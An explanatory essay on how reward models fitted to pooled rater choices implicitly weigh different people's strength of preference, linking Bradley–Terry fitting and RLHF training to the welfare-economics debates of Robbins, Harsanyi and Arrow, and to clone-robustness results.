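# How pooled reward models compare the strength of different people's preferences

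## Utilities, comparisons and the single reward score

A reward model is a function that AI developers use to train chatbots and other language models. It gives each response to a prompt a single number, and training pushes the system towards responses with high numbers. Developers fit the function to the choices of raters, people who pick which of two responses they prefer. Usually they pool these choices, fitting one function to all of them without regard to who chose what. Raters often disagree, though, so fitting a single score involves weighing one person's strong preference against another person's weak one. Welfare economists, who study when one outcome is better than another for a group of people, have argued since the 1930s about such interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person gains or loses more than another, or is better or worse off.

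Suppose a hundred raters compare two responses to someone who asks whether to confront their brother over an unpaid debt. Response A is gentle and a little vague, while Response B is blunt. Seventy raters slightly prefer A but would hardly mind getting B. The other thirty strongly prefer B and find A useless. Which response is better overall?

Suppose that each of the seventy people who prefer A gains an amount *s* from having A rather than B, and each of the thirty who prefer B gains an amount *t* from having B rather than A. The total gain from A is 70*s* and the total gain from B is 30*t*, so B does more good if *t* is more than 7/3 times *s*. Anyone who says that A does more good overall therefore assumes that the thirty care less than about 2.3 times as much as the seventy. Anyone who says B assumes that they care more than that, and anyone who says the two are equally good assumes a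 ratio of exactly 7/3. A defender of majority rule may reply that fairness requires one vote each, however strongly people feel. That is a reason for ignoring strength of preference, but it still weighs weak preferences against strong ones, by counting them equally. A developer who wants one score for each response can't decline to compare A and B, as a philosopher could.

### Two kinds of utility, two kinds of comparison

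Economists represent a person's preferences as utilities, numbers that are higher for options the person likes more. John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes ordinal from cardinal utility. Ordinal utility shows only how a person ranks options, so utilities of 3 and 2 carry the same information as 300 and 2. Cardinal utility also shows the relative size of the differences, so a step from 2 to 6 is twice as large, for that person, as a step from 2 to 4.

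People choose between options, not between differences in utility, so it isn't obvious that those differences mean anything. The standard answer, which Harsanyi takes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, is to look at choices between gambles. Suppose a rater ranks A above C and C above B, and is offered a choice between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B. If the rater takes C, then C's utility is above the midpoint of the other two, so the step from B up to C is larger than the step from C up to A. Enough choices of this kind determine all of a person's utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, just as a temperature scale can have any zero point and any size of degree.

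The zero point and unit of a utility scale don't matter when describing one person's preferences, but the unit matters a great deal when comparing people. The table below gives made-up utilities for Ana, one of the seventy, and Ben, one of the thirty. The first three rows all describe the same Ana, with the same ranking and the same choices between gambles.

| | Ana: A, B | Ben: A, B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Higher sum | Better for whoever is worst off |
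|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 3, 2 | 4, 9 | 7 | 11 | B | A |
| Ana's numbers times 10 | 30, 20 | 4, 9 | 34 | 29 | A | B |
| Ana's numbers plus 100 | 103, 102 | 4, 9 | 107 | 111 | B | B |

Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten reverses the ranking by total utility, though nothing about Ana has changed. Adding a hundred to her original numbers instead leaves B ahead by four, as before. Adding up utilities therefore requires unit comparability, the assumption that one unit means the same for everyone, but not a common zero. Utilitarianism ranks options by total utility (or average utility, which gives the same ranking when the number of people is fixed), so it requires comparing who gains more and by how much, but not who is worse off. Most everyday comparisons are also of this sort. Harsanyi's example is deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert.

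The last column of the table uses a different rule, maximin, which picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. Harsanyi discusses the philosopher John Rawls's version of it. With the starting numbers, the worst-off person has 3 under A and 2 under B, so maximin favours A. If we add a hundred to Ana's numbers, Ben becomes the worst-off person under both responses, with 4 under A and 9 under B, so maximin favours B. Maximin needs level comparability, the assumption that we can say which of two people is better off, but it doesn't need comparable gains. If we change the four starting numbers from 2, 3, 4 and 9 to 0, 3, 4 and 5, keeping their order, maximin still favours A, but the sum switches from favouring B to favouring A, by 7 to 5.

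The two assumptions are not fully independent. Harsanyi points out that someone who accepts only ordinal utility can compare levels between people but can't consistently compare gains. If Ana's gains were comparable with Ben's, they would be comparable with one another through Ben's, which would make Ana's utility cardinal. Someone who accepts cardinal utility and compares levels between people must also accept comparisons of gains. Suppose Ana in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and the same holds for a second pair of situations at a higher level. The difference between the two levels can then be measured in both Ana's units and Ben's, which gives the conversion between them, much as the freezing and boiling points of water give the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

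### From choices to a score, and from the score to a trained system

Raters do not report utilities. They usually read a prompt and two responses and say which response is better. Some interfaces also ask how much better, on a scale of up to eight steps, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers have commonly kept only which response was preferred before fitting the reward model.

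To get from choices to scores they use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response a score *r* and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no meaningful zero. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the comparisons identify differences in reward but not levels. Maximin requires comparing levels of utility across people, so a developer could not apply it to the raters using choices like these, even by fitting a separate model to each person.

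The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of the prompt and response into a single number. Developers adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

loss = −log P(chosen response over rejected response).

The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the chosen response already leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. When it trails, the comparison pulls the two scores about 2.7 times as hard. The fitting stops when the pulls in opposite directions balance. The loss doesn't depend on who made the choice or how much they cared about it.

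The developer then trains the AI system to write responses that score well. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it started. Without the penalty, the system tends to drift into odd text that scores highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for the ideal case, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. Small differences in score can therefore have large effects. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^5, or about 148. A system that once gave both responses equally often would now give A more than 99% of the time to everyone, including people who think like the thirty.

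Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data in the material for the later stages of training. Lambert says it is unknown how much weight these comparisons have relative to AI-generated labels in the latest models. Some developers collect no new comparisons; for example, the *Rufus-Air* (2026) training recipe takes its scores from an existing open reward model.

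### One wavering rater or a hundred divided ones

The idea behind the Bradley–Terry formula comes from earlier work on how a single person's judgments vary. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights, or the same two samples of handwriting, on different occasions gives different answers. He attributed this to fluctuation in how each specimen strikes the observer. Using the size of the fluctuation as the unit of measurement, a psychologist can turn frequencies into distances. Two samples lie close together on the observer's scale if the observer picks the first barely more than half the time, and far apart if the observer nearly always picks it. Thurstone used a bell curve where Bradley and Terry use the logistic function, but the same reasoning applies. For a single rater, the difference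 between two scores is the preference gap (the difference in utility that the rater assigns to the two responses) divided by that rater's choice noise (the randomness in their answers to the same comparison).

Thurstone wrote that his law applies "fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer", but he extended it to groups in which each judge makes each comparison only once. Differences between judges then replace the variation in one judge's repeated judgments. He thought this was safe enough for handwriting "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. The hundred raters in the example of gentle and blunt responses are split in this way.

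Suppose a rater called Carla judges A against B a hundred times and picks A seventy times. The hundred raters would produce the same seventy labels for A and thirty for B if each consistently picked the response they prefer. The loss would be the same in both cases, and so would the fitted lead for A, about 0.85. For Carla, this lead measures a mild preference for A relative to her own inconsistency. It doesn't describe any of the hundred raters, of whom seventy have a small preference for A and thirty have a large one for B. The thirty could care three times or fifty times as much as the seventy without changing a single label. The fitting procedure determines how much influence each preference has, which gives it an implicit weight that nobody chose.

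Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy observations of one common truth. This is often a fair description. Raters misread prompts and get tired, and if the question is which of two summaries leaves out a key fact, the minority may have missed it. Pooling then cancels out mistakes, and Halpern and colleagues grant that the method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. The assumption fails when people understand both responses and want different things. Rawat argues that the pooled score then reflects how the developer sampled the raters, modelled their labels and set up the loss, rather than a neutral "human preference". Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions. One anonymous label per rater can't show which it is for a particular pair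 of responses. To find out, a developer would have to put the same comparison to the same people more than once, or track who gave which label across many prompts and look for raters who consistently agree with each other.

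## Why Robbins denied that utility can be compared between people

The best-known case against interpersonal comparisons comes from Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, tried to separate what economists can establish as science from the assumptions they bring to it. In the last chapter he took apart an argument for redistribution that, he thought, most English economists treated as an axiom:

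1. The more a person has of anything, the less that person values one more unit of it (the law of diminishing marginal utility).
2. So the more income a person has, the less that person values an extra pound.
3. So a rich person values an extra pound less than a poor person does.
4. So moving a pound from the rich to the poor raises total utility, as long as production doesn't suffer.

The first two steps concern one person at different incomes. The third compares two people, and it doesn't follow from them. Suppose that someone with an income of *y* pounds has utility *k* log *y*, where *k* is the person's capacity for satisfaction. An extra pound then adds about *k*/*y*. Whatever *k* is, each extra pound adds less than the one before, so the law holds. Take a clerk with £1,000 and *k* = 1, and a doctor with £2,000 and *k* = 3. An extra pound adds 0.001 for the clerk and 0.0015 for the doctor,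 so moving a pound from the doctor to the clerk lowers the total. Step 3 holds here only if the doctor's *k* is less than twice the clerk's.

### What observation can settle

To answer whether an economist could find out each person's *k*, Robbins began with what economists can observe, which is the order in which a person ranks options. If I buy a loaf for sixpence, I prefer the loaf to anything else that sixpence would buy, and the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf. Economists can build a whole theory of exchange from rankings like these without asking whether I gained more from the sale than the baker did.

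He then imagined two disagreements between observers. The first is about whether a man prefers one good to another at certain prices. The observers can ask him or watch what he does. The second is about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another man gets from £2,000. Asking doesn't help here, because each man may insist that his own satisfaction is greater. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and each man can introspect only about his own. Robbins concluded that we have "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction" against B's.

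The economist William Stanley Jevons had made the point more exactly in 1871, in a passage that *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) reprints in full. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but nobody could ever discover the difference if it was in the same ratio for every feeling. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten, as in the table above, makes a difference of this kind. Even her choices between gambles don't reveal it, so the argument applies to cardinal as well as ordinal utility.

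Robbins knew that people constantly make such comparisons, but they make them differently in different societies, which he took as evidence that the comparisons rest on convention. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Suppose a visitor from elsewhere insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one. We could call his view hateful and warn that it leads to civil strife, but neither of us could show that the other had made a factual mistake. Robbins thought we could defend equality as convenient, or by appeal to "ultimate standards of obligation", but not as a scientific result.

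### Meaningless, untestable or a value judgement

Later writers have attributed three different claims to Robbins. The first is that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. The second is that they are true or false but nobody can test them. The third is that they are value judgements, which economists may make openly as long as they don't present them as science.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the whole profession of the first claim, but Putnam misread him. In the *Essay*, Robbins described the assumptions behind redistribution as ones which, "whether they are true or false, can never be verified". This wording implies that the assumptions are either true or false, which a meaningless sentence cannot be. Robbins's clearest statement is a short reply of 1938 to the Oxford economist Roy Harrod, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal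 Comparisons of Utility*. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes it at length against Putnam. In the reply, Robbins proposed that economists keep saying that a transfer increases social welfare, but add the condition "if equal capacity for satisfaction on the part of the economic subjects be assumed". He thought the justification for this assumption was "more ethical than scientific".

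So Robbins held the third view and based it on the second, but he didn't defend that step enough. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, but a guess about it isn't a value judgement. I think the most plausible reply on Robbins's behalf is that comparisons of utility are different because governments have to act.

A government that sets a tax rate has to choose a value of *k* for each person. If it has no evidence about which values are correct, it must have some other reason for choosing equal ones, such as convenience or ethics.

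Between editions, Robbins's wording moved from a claim about fact toward a claim about value. In the 1932 text of the *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, he wrote that in our hearts "we do not believe that men are equally capable of satisfaction". In the 1935 revision, he changed this to "we do not regard different men's satisfactions from similar means as equally valuable". In the new preface, he called such comparisons "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact".

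Scarantino argues in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that this change misled Robbins's followers. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks inferred that policy advice would be free of value judgements if it avoided comparing utility between people, and in 1939 they proposed to ask only whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. But Robbins also objected that even if economists could measure total utility, no scientific finding could show that society ought to increase it.

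Robbins concluded that economics and ethics could only be placed side by side, not combined. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, replies that this doesn't follow. If no "ought" follows from purely factual premises, then a theory built only on facts will never yield a recommendation. But an economist can build a theory on both factual and ethical premises, including "we should try to maintain full employment". Mongin's objection counts against Robbins's exclusion of ethics from economic science, but not against his demand that economists say which of their premises are ethical.

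### Pigou and the reception of the argument

Robbins cited Francis Edgeworth and Edwin Cannan for the argument he was attacking, and criticised Irving Fisher and Ragnar Frisch for their attempts to measure marginal utility. His pages on redistribution don't mention Arthur Cecil Pigou, whom he is usually said to have refuted. Pigou was the Cambridge economist whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) gave welfare economics its name. Robbins's argument did apply to Pigou's work, since, as Scarantino explains, it put the whole field outside economic science.

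Robbins also didn't object to redistribution as such. In the passages that Mises Wire quotes, he called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and said that calculations that fail to treat people as equal are in most cases "morally revolting". Pigou didn't need utility to be measurable. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he conceded that satisfactions can't be matched with numbers but maintained that one person's can still be greater than another's.

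The first reactions in the journals were mostly hostile. According to Scarantino, Cannan protested that people endow chairs of economics because they expect economists to know what "better off" means. Harrod warned that Robbins's standards would leave the economist "completely stultified" as an adviser. Robbins answered that economists should give advice, just as botanists may have opinions about the layout of gardens. In *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, Colander says that Robbins assigned such advice to a branch he called political economy, which required value judgements, and that economists forgot this part of his message.

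Robbins described the practical implications of his differences with Harrod as "very slender". Scarantino thinks the critics had more at stake, because they wanted their advice to carry the authority of science. Economists never settled whether comparisons of utility were scientific. In *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Drakopoulos (1989) finds that some agreed the comparisons were normative but used them for policy anyway, while others counted them as part of scientific economics.

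### Everyday comparisons

People use evidence to compare each other's gains every day, as when a host gives the last portion to the guest who hasn't eaten since breakfast. Scarantino reports that Lindley Fraser argued in 1932 that such judgements are uncertain, but that a social science shouldn't exclude them because all social relations involve this kind of uncertainty. Harrod added that most of economics was conjecture anyway. In 1938 Terence Hutchison went further and proposed defining comparisons of utility by people's observable reactions to stimuli, which would make them as testable as anything else in economics.

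A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still deny that it compares utility between people. The guest's eagerness shows that food ranks high within that guest's own range of feeling. To conclude that this guest gains more than another, the host must assume that their ranges are about the same size, which is what the sceptic disputes. Hutchison's proposal has a similar problem. Pulse, facial expression and willingness to pay can all be observed, but when they disagree, somebody has to choose which of them counts as utility.

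Pigou noticed the difficulty even though he was defending comparisons. A parent who picks a treat for one son over a treat for the other has judged that the first son's satisfaction would be greater, but the parent had to solve the same problem as the economist to make that judgment. Levy and Peart observe that people don't offer their generosity as a scientific claim. Everyday practice therefore shows that we can't do without comparisons, which Robbins granted.

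The sceptical reply is weaker in extreme cases. With the utility function used above, an extra pound adds more for someone on a billion pounds a year than for someone on £1,000 only if the first person's *k* is over a million times the second's. Few people would take that possibility seriously, and insisting that nobody can refute it seems to demand proof where evidence would be enough. But in the example of the hundred raters, the verdict changes at a ratio of only 7/3, and two people could easily differ by that much in how much they care about the tone of an answer.

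### Other minds

One objection to Robbins is that if we can't know how strongly other people feel, we can't know that they feel anything. Independent Indian's *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) calls his scepticism "a species of solipsism", the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Pigou had argued similarly. He wrote that nobody can prove that other people exist, yet everybody is sure they do. In his view, people resemble one another in the features we can test, so we may infer that they probably resemble one another in the rest, and whoever denies this has the burden of proof. The objection applies to Robbins because he was willing to settle a question about a man's preferences by asking him, which assumes that the man has a mind and that his words mean roughly what ours do.

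The best reply is that only the belief about your preferences can be tested against your choices. If I believe that you prefer tea to coffee, I can predict what you will order, and I may turn out to be wrong. But believing that your *k* is 3 when it is really 1 changes none of my predictions about your choices. So a sceptic can be certain that other people have minds, and know a great deal about what they want, while doubting only claims about how one person's satisfaction compares in size with another's.

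That answers the charge of solipsism but not Pigou's analogy. When two hypotheses fit the observations equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and it would be strange if people with similar bodies and brains felt things a thousand times more or less intensely. Harsanyi later based his own answer on shared human psychology. But Pigou claimed only that a given quantity of goods probably brings similar satisfaction to representative members of large groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and of Leeds, unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. He did not claim this for any two individuals. The seventy and the thirty are also unlike two cities, because they are divided by their reactions to the responses being compared.

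### Stating the comparison openly

A developer who accepts Robbins's argument can still fit reward models, but must state the comparison between people explicitly, in the conditional form that Robbins recommended for taxes. For the hundred raters, the developer would say that if the thirty care on average less than 7/3 times as much as the seventy, the gentle response gives higher average utility. The labels show how many raters prefer each response, but the developer has to assume how strongly the two groups care relative to each other.

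Assuming that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction would not be enough to compare the strength of raters' preferences. That assumption is enough in the tax case because each person's income shows where they are on the shared curve relating income to satisfaction. Raters' labels include no equivalent measure. Two people with the same capacity for satisfaction may differ greatly in how much they care about the way a chatbot discusses a brother's debt, so the developer must also assume something about how much each choice matters to the person who made it.

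A developer can measure how accurately a reward model predicts new raters' choices, and the model may fail this test. But those choices don't depend on how much the raters care, so accurate predictions can't support the claim that high-scoring responses do people more good overall. In a footnote about democracy, Robbins said he was quite willing to assume for convenience that he and his neighbour had equal capacities for satisfaction, but was indignant at being told this was a scientific fact. A developer may likewise defend a weighting as convenient or fair. Raters who disagree can then argue with that defence, which they can't do if the developer presents the weighting as a finding from the data.

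## Arrow's theorem and the information a collective ranking needs

Robbins let economists compare people's utilities as long as they admitted to making a value judgement. In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, in which he looked for a rule that would combine people's rankings of the options into one collective ranking without comparing their utilities. He expanded the paper into a book, *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

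In his book, Arrow describes comparisons between people's utilities as having "no meaning", whereas Robbins thought they might be true or false even though nobody could verify them. Suzumura points out in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type* that Arrow's reason was Leibniz's principle that things with no observable difference between them are the same thing. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten changes nothing that anyone could observe, so on Arrow's view the old and new numbers describe the same facts, and there is no further fact about how her gains compare with Ben's. He built this view into his framework by giving the rule only each person's ranking.

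### The theorem

Taking a majority vote on each pair of options doesn't always produce a collective ranking. Arrow's example has three voters and three options: disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first voter ranks them in that order. The second ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament. The third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three voters prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

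Arrow wanted to know whether any other rule would do better. He required the collective ranking to be complete, meaning that it covers every pair of options (ties are allowed), and transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. He then set five conditions:

1. **Wide domain.** The rule produces a collective ranking however people rank the options. (Arrow's own version is slightly weaker and asks only for a sufficiently wide range of rankings.)
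2. **Positive association.** Suppose the rule puts X above Y. If X then rises or stays where it is in everyone's ranking, and nothing else changes, X stays above Y.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
4. **Non-imposition.** There is no pair for which X comes out at least as good as Y whatever people prefer.
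5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the collective preference, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 together imply unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y. Later versions of the theorem usually assume unanimity directly.

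The proof is short for two people. Suppose Ana prefers X to Y, Ben prefers Y to X, and the collective ranking puts X above Y. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way. Now let Ana rank the options X, Y, Z and let Ben rank them Y, Z, X. The collective ranking puts X above Y, because they disagree about that pair as before, and Y above Z, because both prefer Y to Z. By transitivity it puts X above Z, so Ana also wins on that pair, where Ben prefers Z. Arrow repeated this step until Ana won on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

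The only way to avoid this is to call a tie whenever the two disagree, but that rule can contradict itself. If Ana ranks the options X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them Z, X, Y, both put X above Y, so the collective ranking does too. They disagree about Y and Z, so those two tie, and X must therefore be above Z. But they also disagree about X and Z, so the rule says those two should tie as well.

Arrow still rejected interpersonal comparisons, so he proposed giving up the first condition. A collective ranking is possible if people's values are similar enough to rule out the troublesome combinations.

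### How independence excludes strength of preference

A ranking gives only indirect evidence of how strongly a person feels. If one rater places twenty responses between A and B and another places none, the first probably sees a bigger difference between A and B. Rank-order voting uses this evidence by giving each candidate points for its position on every ballot.

Arrow used this method to explain his third condition. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth, x wins with 10 points and z has 8. If y dies and the rankings otherwise stay the same, x and z tie, even though every voter preferred x to y and nobody has changed their mind about x and z.

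The result changes because each place in a ranking counts as one unit of preference strength for every voter. With y on the ballot, the first two voters put x two places above z, and the third puts z two places above x, so x leads by 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 points. Without y, the first two voters put x only one place above z, so the lead is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Rank-order voting thus compares different people's gains by counting the other candidates each person ranks between x and z. Arrow's third condition excludes this indirect comparison, which he called "comparison with other alternative social states".

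Arrow defended the condition with a second example. A group has divided its bread and wine fairly, with more wine for the wine-lovers and more bread for the abstainers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because tastes for things nobody can have shouldn't affect how people divide what is left. He acknowledged that this was a value judgement.

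His argument is convincing about what people are entitled to but less convincing about evidence, since a person's view of an unavailable option may still help to show how much they care about the available ones. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker condition that lets the collective ranking use the number of options a person places between two others. But how well that number shows the strength of a preference depends on which options are listed, and in the club's election the list depended on when a candidate died.

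### Cardinal utilities don't help by themselves

Arrow gave his rule only ordinal information. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that adding cardinal utilities doesn't remove the impossibility if they can't be compared between people. He replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, which let him vary how much of the information in the numbers a rule could use.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, give a simple proof that Arrow's theorem still holds when utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. Under that assumption, the collective ranking must stay the same when we multiply each person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, choosing both separately for each person. Independence lets us use only each person's utilities for A and B when we rank those two responses. Ana's are 3 for A and 2 for B. By changing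 her unit and zero point, we can turn them into 30 and 20, 3 and 2.99, or any other two numbers with the first one higher. The only fact about Ana that stays the same under all these changes is that she prefers A to B, which Arrow's rankings already include.

The gambles described earlier don't solve this problem. They show how large one of Ana's gaps is relative to another, and that comparison requires at least three responses. Under independence, we can't use the third response when we rank the other two, and without that response her cardinal utilities contain no more usable information than her ranking.

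### What each kind of comparison permits

During the 1970s economists worked out which rules become possible as more comparisons of utility are allowed. The main results come from Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, Robert Deschamps and Gevers, and Kevin Roberts. They first showed when a collective ranking can depend only on people's utilities, a property they called welfarism. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the original welfarism result to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to Sen. That result requires a wide domain, independence, and the condition that two options are equally good if every person has the same utility under both.

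The table below shows which rules remain under each assumption. Every row assumes a wide domain, independence and some form of unanimity. The last three rows also assume that the rule treats everyone alike. Leximin refines maximin by comparing the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if those are tied, and so on.

| What we can compare between people | Changes to the numbers that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain | Result due to |
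|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinal utility) | Any change that keeps each person's own order | Dictatorship | Arrow |
| Nothing (cardinal utility) | A separate unit and zero for each person | Dictatorship | Sen |
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Follow the person in a fixed position, such as the worst-off (maximin); leximin | Roberts; d'Aspremont and Gevers |
| Units | A common unit, but a separate zero for each person | Total utility | d'Aspremont and Gevers |
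| Levels and units (full comparability) | A common unit and a common zero | Total utility, maximin, leximin, and mixtures of average utility and equality | Roberts; Deschamps and Gevers |

Some entries need a further technical condition. Dictatorship and the fixed-position rules are the only rules left if small changes in utility can't cause jumps in the ranking. Leximin allows such jumps, and d'Aspremont and Gevers used other conditions to single it out, including a mild preference for equality.

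Full comparability permits the most rules, but doesn't help us choose between them. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, give the general form as average utility plus a term that depends on how far each person is from the average. One such rule scores an option as

average + γ × (utility of the worst-off person − average),

where γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 gives utilitarianism, and setting it to 1 gives maximin. With the starting numbers for Ana and Ben, Response A scores 3.5 − 0.5γ and Response B scores 5.5 − 3.5γ. B is therefore better if γ is below 2/3, and A is better if γ is above it.

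Deschamps and Gevers narrowed the choice by requiring the ranking to ignore anyone a change doesn't affect. With at least three people and a mild preference for equality, this leaves only leximin and rules that agree with total utility whenever the totals differ. In Mongin (2019), *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, Hammond, an economist, says choosing between these two seems to need deeper principles.

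Matt and his co-authors study which rooftop solar panels a grid operator should turn down when the local network is overloaded. They doubted that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household, so they relaxed independence instead of allowing comparisons between households. Their rule uses two reference points for each household, a guaranteed minimum and the most it could have if it didn't share the grid. It measures how far each household gets from the first to the second, as a share of that range, and makes the smallest share as large as possible. This avoids comparing kilowatts, but the reference points bring back a comparison between households, because the rule treats half of one household's range as equivalent to half of another's.

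### Arrow's later view

Arrow gradually became more willing to consider interpersonal comparisons. In the 1963 second edition of his book, he discussed what he called extended sympathy, the ability to judge that it is better to be one person in one situation than another person in a different situation, such as Ana with Response A rather than Ben with Response B. Arrow thought that many ordinary judgements about welfare relied on this ability, but he left open whether a theory of social choice could be built on it. The same edition still contained his statement that interpersonal comparisons have no meaning.

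In Mongin's interview, Hammond recalls how Patrick Suppes and then Sen formalised these judgements as rankings of pairs, each consisting of a situation and a person. Such a ranking provides level comparability, which is enough for maximin and leximin. It also suggests a weaker version of independence, in which the ranking of two options may use comparisons between people, but only those involving the two options.

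Arrow (1978), in *Extended Sympathy and the Possibility of Social Choice*, took up this work, including Hammond's. He accepted that extended sympathy could support a theory of justice, but he ended by suggesting that it denies something important about individuality, because to imagine being someone else, I have to treat that person as a list of qualities that I could have too. He admitted that he couldn't state the objection well.

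In practice, Ana and Ben may also disagree about whose position is better. A collective ranking built on extended sympathy needs either one shared set of these judgements or a way to combine different ones, and combining them raises Arrow's problem again.

Raters' labels contain no judgements of this kind, because each rater compares the responses only from their own position.

### Which condition a reward model breaks

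A reward model gives every response a number, so its ranking of responses is complete and transitive. If each rater answers consistently, the labels contain only the raters' rankings. Arrow's theorem then applies, and the fitting procedure must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

A developer could avoid the theorem by not producing a ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a system directly on the shares of raters who prefer one response to another. It aims for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. In Arrow's cycle, it would choose each of the three options a third of the time. But the method uses the same labels, so it gains no direct information about how much each rater cares.

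Developers who fit a single score usually violate independence. An unrestricted model, which can give each response any score, ranks responses by their Borda score, the share of comparisons that a response wins against a randomly drawn rival. This ranking respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the procedure works for any set of rankings if the developer adds a small penalty to keep the scores finite. By Arrow's theorem, the procedure must therefore violate independence.

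Suppose the developer in the hundred-rater example adds Response C, which gives the same blunt advice as B but also insults the brother. The seventy rank the responses A, B, C. The thirty find A useless and rank them B, C, A. The developer then adds a near-copy of C, which every rater treats as equal to C. The table shows the fitted Bradley–Terry model when raters compare every pair equally often.

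| Responses compared | Share of comparisons A wins | Share of comparisons B wins | Lead of A's score over B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| A, B, C | 70% | 65% | 0.16 |
| A, B, C, near-copy of C | 70% | 77% | −0.27 |

All hundred raters prefer B to C, so each extra version of C adds a comparison that B always wins, while A wins only 70% of the time against each version. With two versions of C, B overtakes A, although seventy raters still prefer A to B. If β is 0.1, the score in the second row multiplies the trained system's odds of A against B by about 5, and the score in the third row divides them by about 14.

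Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fitting method has this weakness in general. Even with unlimited data, the method is not robust to approximate clones, meaning that the change in scores from adding a response does not always shrink to zero as that response gets closer to an existing one.

Procaccia and his co-authors also demonstrated the effect with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. When they added near-duplicates to the data, the highest average score went to descriptions about art.

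This result comes from one prompt with simulated raters, and Procaccia and his co-authors draw no conclusion about how often duplicates cause problems in practice. Halpern and colleagues suggest duplicates are likely because language models tend to produce many versions of the same few answers. The number of versions in a dataset therefore partly reflects how the developer sampled them.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They treat responses as points in a space and weight each one by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third gives those two a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They proved that this method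 is robust to approximate clones, and in the Paris test its average scores for the three topics barely changed.

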